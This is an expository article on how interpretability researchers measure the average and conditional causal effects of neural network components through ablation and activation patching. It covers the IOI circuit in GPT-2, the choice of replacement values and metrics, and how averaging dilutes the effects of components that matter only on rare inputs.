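# Average and Conditional Causal Effects of Model Components in Interpretability Research

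## Ablation, average effects and conditional effects

In interpretability research, the average causal effect of a component is the mean change in a neural network's output, over a set of inputs, when a researcher switches the component off or overwrites it. A conditional causal effect is the same mean over only the cases that meet a stated condition, such as prompts of a certain kind, one position in the text, or runs in which another part of the network is also switched off. Researchers use average effects to rank components and to decide which to include in an explanation of the network's behaviour. Average and conditional effects can differ greatly. A component with an average effect near zero may determine the output on a small share of inputs, and one with a large average effect may have no effect on most inputs.

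Researchers measure these effects as part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a trained network does through the computations of its parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) divides that work into decomposing the network, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them. Measuring effects provides much of the evidence for the hypotheses and most of the tests.

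### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back, so the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream itself does no processing. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable next token.

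A layer consists of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. The heads run in parallel, and each one reads information from the stream at some token positions and writes it into the stream at another. The MLP processes each position separately and is made up of neurons, each with a single number as its activation. Because the heads' outputs are added together, a researcher can remove one head's contribution without changing those of the other heads in that layer. The effects on later layers are not additive, since every later layer reads the altered stream and may change its output as a result.

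Heads and neurons are convenient units, but a single one may have several unrelated functions. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) give the hypothetical case of a neuron sensitive to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, and they judge that attention heads almost always have several functions too. Many researchers have therefore turned to learned features, which are directions in activation space that an auxiliary network, usually a sparse autoencoder, picks out so that only a few are active on any one input. An average may describe a unit with several functions poorly, because the unit's effect will probably depend on which function the input calls for. "Component" here means a neuron, a head, a layer, a learned feature, or a connection between two parts.

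### Replacing a component

Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as zero or the component's mean output over a dataset. Activation patching instead uses the component's output on a different prompt as the replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and stores its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component's output with the stored Louvre value, and checks how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". The Colosseum prompt, which shows the behaviour under study, is the clean prompt. The Louvre prompt, which supplies the replacement, is the counterfactual prompt (many papers call it "corrupted").

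Ablating a component changes the output if the component contributes anything that matters for this prompt, including the information that the sentence is in English. Patching from the Louvre prompt keeps the language and sentence form the same, so it identifies components that deal with the landmark.

Either way, the researcher needs a metric, a number that scores the output. Common choices are the loss (which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the true next token), accuracy, and the logit difference (the logit of the right token minus that of a particular wrong one).

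### The running example

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, by the logit difference between the two names. Across 100,000 prompts, the mean difference was 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The researchers then proposed a circuit, a subset of components and connections that they claimed carries out the behaviour. It contains 26 of the 144 heads, in seven groups. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads detect that the name has occurred before. Induction Heads produce the same signal using the output of Previous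 Token Heads, which copy information about the first "John" to the token after it. S-Inhibition Heads move the signal to the end of the prompt and turn the attention of the Name Mover Heads away from "John", and the Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name into the output. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the name they attend to. Backup Name Mover Heads copy the name only when the Name Mover Heads have been ablated. With every head outside the circuit ablated, 87% of the logit difference remained.

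GPT-2 small is much smaller than current models, and findings about it may not carry over to them. Researchers still use the task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the practical reasons: the answer is a single token, the templates vary along controlled dimensions, and the model gets some prompts wrong. Accuracy in that study was 79.7%, compared with Wang and colleagues' 99.3%, which measures only how often the model ranks "Mary" above "John".

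### The effect on one input and its averages

Take a component c, an input x and a metric m. The effect of c on that one input is

Δ(x) = m(intact, x) − m(c replaced, x)

With the logit difference as the metric, a positive Δ means that the component was helping the right answer and a negative Δ that it was hurting. Mueller and colleagues call this quantity the indirect effect and write it, as here, for a single input. The average effect over a dataset of n inputs is

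average effect = [Δ(x₁) + Δ(x₂) + … + Δ(xₙ)] / n

and the conditional effect given a condition g is the mean of Δ(x) over only those inputs for which g holds. Many papers go straight to the average. When Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define the effect that activation patching estimates, the expectation is part of the definition.

If a researcher divides the dataset into non-overlapping groups, the average effect is the sum of the groups' conditional effects, each weighted by the group's share of the data. An online methods guide, *A03 — Rubin Potential Outcomes / CATE*, illustrates this with an imagined head whose average effect is 0.3. The head might have an effect of 0.3 on every input, or, if a third of the inputs are syntactically complex, an effect of 0.9 on those and 0.0 on simple ones. In the second case, the average would fall to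 0.09 if only a tenth of the inputs were complex, even though the head had not changed.

### Treatment effects, and where the analogy with medicine stops

Statisticians have worked with the same pair of averages for decades, and their vocabulary applies directly to ablation. Holland (1986) summarizes their model in *Statistics and Causal Inference* and traces it to Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*. Each unit in a population, such as a patient or a pupil, has two potential outcomes, one under treatment and one under control, and the causal effect on that unit is the difference between them. The average treatment effect is the mean of this difference over the population. The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the mean among units with given characteristics, and *Nonparametric Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment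 Effects* (2021) writes it as τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

| Statistics | Interpretability |
|---|---|
| Unit | One input |
| Treatment | The component runs normally |
| Control | A researcher replaces the component's output |
| Outcome | The metric |
| Average treatment effect | Average effect over the dataset |
| Conditional average treatment effect | Conditional effect |

Holland insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. Likewise, a model component such as an attention head has an effect only relative to the value that replaces it.

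In medicine and education, nobody can observe a treatment's effect on a single person. A pupil who has spent a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also have spent that year on the old one. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, a researcher can still estimate the average effect by treating some people, leaving others untreated, and subtracting the untreated group's mean outcome from the treated group's. The individual effects remain unknown, and *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) describes a truly individual effect as "fundamentally unobservable".

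Holland also describes cases in which the problem nearly disappears. Someone who flicks a light switch can be fairly sure of both outcomes if they assume that the result without the treatment does not depend on when one looks, and that having looked once does not change the later result of the treatment. No experiment can fully confirm these assumptions for a light switch or a piece of laboratory equipment. A network with fixed weights satisfies them by construction, because it processes each prompt from scratch and a run does not change the weights. The researcher runs x with the component intact, runs the same x with the component replaced, and subtracts. The estimator in the guide just mentioned subtracts these two outcomes for each prompt before it averages, even though the guide repeats the medical doctrine that no one observes both outcomes for one prompt.

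Researchers can measure a component's effect on each input, so they don't need the average as a substitute. Measuring all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts takes 1,000 intact runs and 144,000 runs with one head replaced, and yields 144,000 effects on single inputs. Reporting only the 144 means is often sensible, since a ranking needs one number per head and the claim of interest is usually about a behaviour rather than one sentence. But averaging discards the individual effects, which a medical trial can never observe. If the mean logit difference falls from 3.5 to 3.0 when a head is missing, every prompt may have lost 0.5, or one prompt in ten may have lost 5, and the two means alone cannot distinguish these cases.

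As in medical statistics, researchers still have to infer effects beyond their sample, because they observe effects only on the prompts they ran. The sample may contain very few prompts that meet a rare condition, and in such cases statisticians' tools for finding subgroups, such as causal forests, are useful.

### What an effect can be conditional on

A component's effect can depend on the input, the token position and the state of other components. Each kind of dependence requires a separate experiment.

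A researcher who has stored Δ(x) for every prompt can measure how the effect depends on the input without running the model again. They can group the prompts by template, sentence length or name order and take the mean within each group. Choosing which grouping to try is the hard part.

Because a head's effect depends on token position, researchers have to decide where to intervene. Wang and colleagues treat the same head at two positions as two separate nodes, and counted this way, their 26 heads make up 1.1% of the model's (head, position) pairs. Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John", and Name Mover Heads act at the final token. Replacing a head at every position therefore measures something different from replacing it only at the position where it contributes. Position also matters in running text, where the model predicts a next token at every position. The mean loss over a passage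 is an average over those positions, so a head that matters only where a name recurs will affect few of the terms in that average.

To study dependence on other components, a researcher has to intervene twice. In an intact run the input fixes every activation, so sorting prompts never shows how component c would behave with component d missing. The researcher has to replace d, then replace both, and compare:

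Δ(x, given d replaced) = m(d replaced, x) − m(c and d replaced, x)

The difference between this and the ordinary Δ(x) is one measure of interaction, the part of a component's effect that depends on what other components are doing. Interaction can be large. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well at IOI when they knocked out any single MLP after the first layer, but could not do the task at all when they knocked out all of those MLPs together.

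An average effect is unconditional only relative to a dataset, because every dataset already restricts the input. Holland defines a conditional expectation as an average over a subset of the population. IOI prompts are a very small subset of English text, so a head's average effect over them is highly conditional relative to ordinary writing. Even an average over a large web corpus depends on how the corpus was collected. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results hold for the prompt distribution used and don't support claims about the model's behaviour outside it.

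A small change to a prompt can take it out of the distribution. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeats the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two clauses of an IOI prompt. The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts. Inserting a sentence that repeated "John" raised the difference slightly, to 3.64, so the extra length did not cause the drop. With "Mary" repeated, the S-Inhibition Heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which the researchers say is beyond their analysis. They had measured those heads' effects as averages over prompts in which only one name repeats.

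### Two errors

Sharkey and colleagues consider a network's decision-making understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. These predictions get worse when a researcher treats a component's average effect as a property of the component alone.

One error is to call a component unimportant because its average effect is small. Common practice makes this error easy to make. Mueller and colleagues describe the usual search as scoring every component, typically by its indirect effect, and keeping the highest scorers, so low scorers are dropped before anyone has looked at their effects on single inputs. The mean would be near zero if a component did nothing on any input, but also if it decided the output on one prompt in a thousand, if it helped on half the prompts and hurt equally on the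 rest, or if another component made up for its absence.

The opposite error is to call a component generally important because its average effect is large. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, reports an example from IOI. Its author and a collaborator, Jacob Drori, had found a learned feature that seemed important for the task, and the average effect over all IOI prompts supported this. The feature's activations then showed that it was involved only in prompts where the subject's name comes first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave…", and not in those that open with "Mary and John". A strong effect on half of a dataset still gives a sizeable mean over all of it. The note gives no effect sizes for the two name orders, and its author guessed in a later comment, without a rigorous test, that the circuit as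 a whole was not unduly affected.

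## What the component is replaced with and how the change is scored

To measure Δ(x), a component's effect on a single input, the researcher has to choose a replacement value and a metric. A poor choice of either can hide a real contribution even before effects are averaged across inputs, or produce a large Δ(x) that has little to do with what the component computes.

### What a replacement removes and what it adds

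Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can damage the output. Deletion removes information about the input x that later layers would have used, and it is the only one of the two that reflects what the component contributed. Spoofing introduces false information, either by making later layers process x as if it were a different input or by giving them a mixture of signals that no training input produced.

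They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, a sensible output would be 50% for each label, which gives a loss of about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 100%, and the loss is infinite.

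The common replacement values differ in both respects:

| Ablation | Value that goes in | Information it removes | Damage it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Everything the component writes, including any part that never changes | The network may never have met a zero there |
| Mean | The component's mean output over a dataset | Differences between inputs in that dataset | A mean of several outputs may resemble none of them |
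| Resample | Its output on another input, drawn at random | Differences between inputs in that dataset | Specific information about the wrong input |
| Counterfactual | Its output on a matched prompt with some detail changed | The changed detail | A wrong version of that detail |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest average loss | Differences between inputs in that dataset | The least that any constant adds, which may still be something |

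*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component, even though it looks like the natural way to switch one off. Zero would be neutral in a network trained with dropout, which sets random units to zero during training, because later layers would learn to treat a zero as missing information. Li and Janson reject retraining as a remedy because it produces a different model from the one under study.

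Counterfactual ablation is activation patching from a matched prompt. Li and Janson call it partial because the two prompts share most of their words, so the replacement still carries information about x. This overlap keeps spoofing low, but each task needs a suitable counterfactual, and different designs can give different results. A mean can also carry information about x unintentionally. Prompts in the IOI dataset vary in length, so at the last position of the longest prompt, the mean is just that prompt's own value. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling the late positions.

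### A head that always writes the same vector

Suppose an attention head writes the same vector on every IOI prompt, and this vector raises the logit of every first name by 3. On one prompt, the intact model gives "Mary" a logit of 5, "John" 2 and "the" 4. If we treat these as the only candidates, the probability of "Mary" is 0.71.

Zero ablation lowers both names by 3 points, "Mary" to 2 and "John" to −1, so "the" becomes the top prediction and the probability of "Mary" falls to 0.12. Mean, resample, counterfactual and optimal constant ablation all have exactly zero effect on every prompt. The original vector is identical across prompts, so each of these four methods replaces it with the same vector.

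Both answers are partly right. The head's output carries no information about which IOI prompt the model is processing, so it can't help the model choose between Mary and John, but it does help the model produce a name. If the researcher took the mean over ordinary text, where the head might write this vector only when a name should come next, mean ablation would show an effect too. A result from mean ablation therefore depends on the dataset used to compute the mean.

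The measured effect also depends on the metric. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3 both before and after zero ablation, so a researcher using that metric would find no effect with any of the five methods.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, write a head's output as the sum of a constant part, which is its average over prompts, and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the varying part. The two methods should therefore agree when the constant part is small, and *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) provides evidence for this. The study ablated units that respond to grammar and compared the drops in accuracy under the two methods. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose mean activations are close to zero, the drops correlated at 0.988 or higher.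 The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose mean activations are often well away from zero.

The choice of replacement may hardly matter in one model and matter a lot in another. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the five heads most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered the score by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, according to *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). For factual recall in GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranks the first layer's MLP first among 24 groups of components under zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping between prompts, though the sizes of the effects depend on the method. The rankings of less important components are less reliable. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well single-head ablation identifies the backup heads for IOI. Scores range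 from 0.603 with zero ablation to 0.753 with mean ablation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The choice matters even more for faithfulness, where a researcher replaces everything outside a circuit at once. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases under zero replacement and 3% under resampling.

The choice between zeroing a head's output and replacing it with its mean can change which head appears responsible for a feature. In 2026 an independent researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a feature that responds when a word or phrase recurs, as in the induction pattern "A B … A", after which the model should predict B. Zeroing head 3 of that layer cut the feature's activation by 57%, against 12% for head 6, and the researcher began to write up head 3 as its source. But replacing head 3's output with its mean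 raised the activation by 7%, and no head in the layer changed it by more than about 14% under this method. Head 6 reduced a different feature's activation by about 30% when ablated by either method. The experiment covered one layer of one model on synthetic sequences and did not include a resample test, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but not how often.

Mean ablation can be a poor choice when prompts vary so much that a representative mean is hard to construct. Park and colleagues faced this problem when studying which heads a reasoning model needs for competition mathematics. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, mean-ablating five supposed reasoning heads lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, and so did mean-ablating five heads from the base model's circuit. The researchers chose zero ablation as a deliberately harsh test, and read a large drop only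 as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson start from a different question: how well could the model have done without this component's information? If two replacements both carry no information about the input and one does more damage, the extra damage can't come from the missing information. The replacement to use is therefore the one that does least damage:

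a* = the value of a that minimises the mean over x of L( M(x, with c set to a), M(x) )

Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction, and the loss L measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from it. The same constant a* replaces the component's output on every input. a* has no closed-form expression, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

No uninformative replacement can give a lower expected loss than the constant a*. If a researcher draws the replacement at random, independently of x, as in resample ablation, the expected loss is an average of the losses that each possible draw would give as a constant. None of those losses is below the loss at a*, so their average isn't either. Zero and the mean are constants, so by definition they can't give a lower loss than a*. The mean is the optimal constant in the special case where later layers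 respond linearly to the component and the loss is squared distance. Later layers in a transformer are far from linear, and Li and Janson argue that the mean can then be an arbitrarily poor choice.

They compared the methods on IOI, using all 156 attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the loss increase under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the increase under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. If their argument holds, most of the loss increase measured with the older methods for a typical component was damage done by the replacement. They also ranked the components under each method and compared each ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which they consider the best of the older methods where a good counterfactual exists. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and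 resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

That comparison depends on the accuracy of the reference ranking, since nobody knows the true importance of GPT-2's heads. Li and Janson acknowledge that they have no entirely precise definition of importance either. They also concede that spoofing can remain if a component always conveys strong and exact information, because no constant can then serve as a compromise between inputs. When a researcher ablates many components at once, fitted constants might even activate a mechanism that the intact model does not use for the task. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks because keeping spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity.

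The average effect equals the weighted sum of the groups' conditional effects only if every group uses the same replacement. For example, a head might write one vector on prompts that begin "Mary and John" and another on prompts that begin "John and Mary". A single constant fitted to all the prompts can't match both vectors, so replacing the head's output with it has an effect. A constant fitted to each group separately, or each group's mean, reproduces the head's output exactly, so both conditional effects are zero. A researcher who compares groups should therefore use one replacement value for the whole dataset, or report which group supplied the value.

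### Ablating something other than the head

The replacement also has to happen at the right point in the computation. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an error in existing code for zeroing heads in GPT-2 small. The 12 heads in a layer each produce a short vector. The attention block joins these vectors end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix, which mixes all 12 heads into every number that the block returns. The code zeroed a head-sized slice of the returned vector, which removed part of every head's contribution and left most of the intended head's in place. To remove a single head, the code has to zero its slice before the multiplication.

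Huang compared the two versions on a copying task, in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and should produce the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the faulty code and the corrected code correlated at r = 0.057, and their five most important heads did not overlap. On DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001, again with no overlap. Because the faulty code raises no error and returns plausible numbers, Huang includes tests with the corrected version that check which values the code sets to zero.

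### Scores with no room to move

Accuracy on one prompt is either 0 or 1, and it changes only when a different token becomes the most likely. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.90 and "John" 0.05, and ablating a head changes these to 0.50 and 0.40. "Mary" is still the most likely token, so the effect on accuracy is zero. But the log-probability of "Mary" falls from −0.11 to −0.69, an effect of 0.59 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If every prompt in a dataset behaves this way, the mean effect on accuracy is zero even though the head matters on every prompt.

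Accuracy can't fall below zero either. If the right answer has a probability of 0.02 and ranks tenth, and ablation cuts that probability to 0.002, accuracy on that example stays at zero even though the log-probability drops by 2.3 nats.

Huang's two tasks are at these extremes. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, with a mean log-probability of −0.83, or a probability of about 0.44 for the right word. A typical right answer could therefore lose a good deal of probability and still rank first. On small additions such as "Q: 7+12=", the model scored 0.0%, so accuracy could not drop any lower, but the mean log-probability was −7.44 and could still fall.

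A score of zero after an ablation can also be hard to interpret. When Park and colleagues zeroed a group of heads linked to trivia questions in their 1.5-billion-parameter model, its scores on all four reasoning benchmarks fell to zero. The model would score zero whether it could no longer do mathematics or could no longer write a coherent sentence. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing the heads found the same way raised the score on a mathematics competition from 40 to 50.

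The baseline score may depend on the replacement. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses an accuracy score whose baseline is 0 when components take their values from a counterfactual prompt and about 0.5 when they are set to zero. This is probably because a fully patched model gives the counterfactual prompt's answer, while a fully zeroed model has no information about the prompt and is right about half the time. The study rescales its scores before comparing the two replacements.

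Continuous metrics avoid the threshold problem, but they still measure different things. The logit difference was unaffected by the constant head above because that head raised the logits of both names equally. Researchers can also score the ablated model against either the right answers or the intact model's predictions. Li and Janson describe a model that reaches a good answer and then adds noise, which changes individual predictions without changing the average loss. The component that adds the noise has an average effect when the ablated model is scored against the intact model's predictions, but not when it is scored against the right answers.

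### Comparing a head with other heads

Using the corrected code and log-probability as the metric, Huang tested whether the highest-scoring heads do more than arbitrary heads would. Picking the top five of 144 heads will always turn up some that look important, so Huang selected them on 100 copying prompts and measured their effect on another 100. The mean effect was 0.412 nats. A thousand random sets of five heads had a mean effect of 0.029 nats, and none matched the selected five. Four of the five were in the first two layers, where ablation might do more harm in general, so Huang also drew a thousand sets from the same layers. Those averaged 0.051 nats, and none came close to 0.412.

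The selected heads therefore matter for copying, but they may matter just as much for other tasks. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on addition by 0.139 nats, and 7.8% of random sets had a gap at least that large. In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, which Huang had committed to in advance, the gap shrank to 0.056 nats, and 27.4% of random sets matched or exceeded it. On DistilGPT2, the selected heads had a clearly larger effect on copying.

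All of these measurements used zero ablation, which Huang names as a limitation. This limitation is serious for GPT-2, because zero and mean ablation agreed poorly in that model in the grammar experiments. For some of the five heads, part of the measured effect might come from removing a constant output that GPT-2 needs for any text, which would also fit the weak preference for copying. Rerunning the test with mean ablation would help settle this.

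### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Even with sound code and a good metric, patching and ablation may give opposite verdicts on the same component. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows why in an idealised model. The network's decision depends on whether a score s(x) is positive or negative, and the score is a sum of separate contributions, one from each component. Let k(x) be one component's contribution on input x. For a pair of inputs A and B that call for opposite decisions:

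- patching the component from A into B changes B's score by k(A) − k(B);
- ablating the component on B changes B's score by −k(B).

Patching thus measures how much the contribution differs between the two inputs, and ablation measures how large it is on one of them. Either quantity can be large when the other is small. Khemais constructs a case in which each component contributes −0.5 on B and +1 on A. With two such components and nothing else, the scores are −1 for B and +2 for A. Patching either component from A into B changes B's score to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which flips the decision. Ablating either one leaves a score of −0.5, so the decision stands. One might infer from patching that each component controls the decision, and from ablation that neither is needed. The reverse happens with the head that always writes the same vector, where patching changes nothing but ablation removes a large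 contribution.

Khemais ablates by editing the network's weights, which changes every later run, whereas patching changes a single run. This difference does not cause the disagreement, because removing directions from one component's output during a run is mathematically equivalent to removing the same directions from its output weights. In the trained networks, the results of the two methods differed by less than 0.00001 logits.

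Khemais tested the predictions in small transformers trained on a synthetic lookup task. Each input lists pairs of keys and values, followed by a marker and a token. In format A the token is the key to look up, while in format B it is a disguised key that the network must first recover by undoing a fixed substitution. In one network, patching a single MLP between formats changed the answer in 85% of cases, but with that MLP ablated the network still answered 57% of inputs in the receiving format correctly.

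The "conditional collapse" of the title occurs when an ablation leaves the network unable to distinguish the two formats, so it treats both the same way. In the idealised model, both inputs in a matched pair end up with the same score, midway between their original scores, if and only if the removed contributions were equal and opposite on the two inputs and nothing else in the network distinguishes the inputs. The network then gets one input right and the other wrong.

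With a single head ablated, one of the trained networks undid the substitution even in format A, which has none. It gave the resulting wrong answer on 93% of format A inputs and stayed correct on 96.3% of format B inputs. When Khemais also ablated the MLP in the same layer, the network read tokens literally, answering 99.7% of format A inputs correctly and giving the literal, wrong answer on 97.7% of format B inputs. Accuracy on an even mix of the two formats would be about 50% after either ablation, even though the first causes errors mostly on format A and the second mostly on format B.

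The formulas for patching and ablation are simple arithmetic and hold for any network that fits the idealised model. Real transformers fit it only approximately, because ablating a head also changes what the MLP after it contributes. Even in the small networks Khemais tested, a relaxed version of the conditions for collapse held in only 10% of the cases checked. The idealised predictions got worse as components interacted more, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 ablations. Khemais first saw a clean cutoff between good and bad predictions in 14 of those ablations, but withdrew it when nine of the full 39 did not fit it. The networks were all small and trained on synthetic lookup tasks, so the experiments don't show how often patching and ablation disagree in a language model.

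## Components that matter only on rare inputs

A researcher can miss a component's effect by averaging over inputs where the component does nothing, even with a sound replacement value and a continuous metric. The rarer the inputs where the component matters, the more the average understates its effect on them.

### The dilution formula

Let p be the share of a dataset's inputs that meet a condition, such as being in French. Weighting the conditional effects of these inputs and of the rest by their shares gives

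average effect = p × (mean effect where the condition holds) + (1 − p) × (mean effect elsewhere)

If the component does nothing elsewhere, the average is simply p times the conditional effect.

Take two components and count the effect as the rise in loss, in nats, when a researcher ablates one of them:

| | Rise on the rare tokens (0.1% of the data) | Rise on all other tokens | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|
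| Component A | 2 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Component B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

B's average effect is five times as large as A's, but on the rare tokens A's effect is 200 times as large as B's. A rise of 2 nats in loss divides the probability of the right token by 7.4, for example from 0.74 to 0.10, whereas a rise of 0.01 nats would reduce 0.74 only to 0.73. The ranking by average effect depends on the dataset, because A would overtake B if the rare tokens made up more than 0.5% of the data.

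Small effects on ordinary tokens can also obscure a large effect on rare ones when the two are averaged together. If ablating A also raised the loss by 0.002 nats on every ordinary token, those increases would contribute as much to the average as the 2-nat increase on the rare tokens.

### The dispute over selective units

Researchers argued about this in 2018, over image classifiers. Earlier work had found many units that respond mainly to one kind of image or object, and had treated them as clues to how the networks work. (A unit here is a neuron or, in a convolutional network, a feature map, which holds the responses of one filter across the whole image.) Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such units matter more than others. They measured each unit's class selectivity as

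selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that is equally active on every class and 1 for a unit that is active on only one.

Morcos and colleagues then set units to zero one at a time and recorded the change in loss on test images. In a small network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), the rank correlation between selectivity and the effect of ablation was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, ablating selective units did no more damage than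 ablating others. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that studying a network by examining them may be misleading. They noted that they had measured only class selectivity, so the result might not extend to units selective for other features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran a similar experiment but also recorded the drop in accuracy for each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs in 365 classes of scene. Ablating an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Ablating a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In the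 last convolutional layer, more than half of the single-unit ablations lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but none lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

The dilution formula reconciles these figures. The Places test has 200 images in each of its 365 classes, so each class has a weight of 1/365, or 0.27%. The 23-point drop on youth hostels therefore lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points, and the 15-point drop on bedrooms lowers it by 0.04. Together they account for about half of the overall drop. If removing a unit took accuracy on one class from 100% to zero and affected no other class, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.27 points.

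Picking out the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some class will do badly by chance. As a control, Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated a layer's activations and zeroed one coordinate, which erased a random direction instead of a real unit. They picked the worst class the same way in both cases, and real units produced larger worst-class drops than random directions did.

They also reproduced the earlier correlation. Removing a more selective unit tended to lower overall accuracy less, but it lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class more. They then trained a classifier on units from three copies of AlexNet to predict which class a unit's removal would hurt most. Using only the unit's selectivity for each class, the classifier was right for 38% of the units in two other copies, compared with 0.3% for random guessing among the 365 classes.

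Dilution makes a result like that of Morcos and colleagues less surprising. If removing either of two units does equal damage to each class it affects, but one unit affects a single class and the other affects ten, the first has a tenth of the average effect. A selective unit can therefore rank low on average even if it has a large effect on its own class. Dilution is probably not the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and the negative correlation came mostly from early layers. The networks also differed. Morcos and colleagues trained their convolutional networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, while the AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues used as their baseline had none. Both groups found that batch normalisation leaves single units with less class-specific information.

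Morcos and colleagues had good evidence that class selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's effect on overall loss. They could not show that selective units are dispensable, because they did not measure the loss on the classes those units respond to. Zhou and colleagues had good evidence that, in the networks they trained, recognising certain classes depends heavily on single units. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units are important for most classes, some only for specific classes, and some for none.

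Neither experiment shows whether a network has to develop selective units to perform well. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) makes this objection to all single-unit ablation, which tests only what an already trained network relies on. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem by penalising class selectivity during training, and found that networks do not need to learn it. This is compatible with the bed unit mattering for bedrooms. The network Zhou and colleagues studied used that unit, though a network trained under the penalty would have to recognise bedrooms by other means.

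### Neurons for one language

Language models also have units like these. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for them in the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained classifiers to recognise a property of the text from at most k neurons. Setting k = 1 picks out the single neuron that best predicts the property. For French, they found a neuron that is active on French text and almost nowhere else.

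The researchers then held the neuron at zero on every token and compared the loss across languages. In the 70-million-parameter model, ablating one neuron raised the loss on French sequences by 8% on average and left other text nearly unaffected. If French made up 1% of a corpus and all text had a similar loss before the ablation, the overall loss would rise by about 0.08%.

The 8% is itself an average over all the tokens in a French passage. Gurnee and colleagues think such neurons help the model interpret tokens that occur in several languages. For example, they found a neuron that is active on the keyword "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. If the French neuron works similarly, its effect is probably concentrated on ambiguous tokens.

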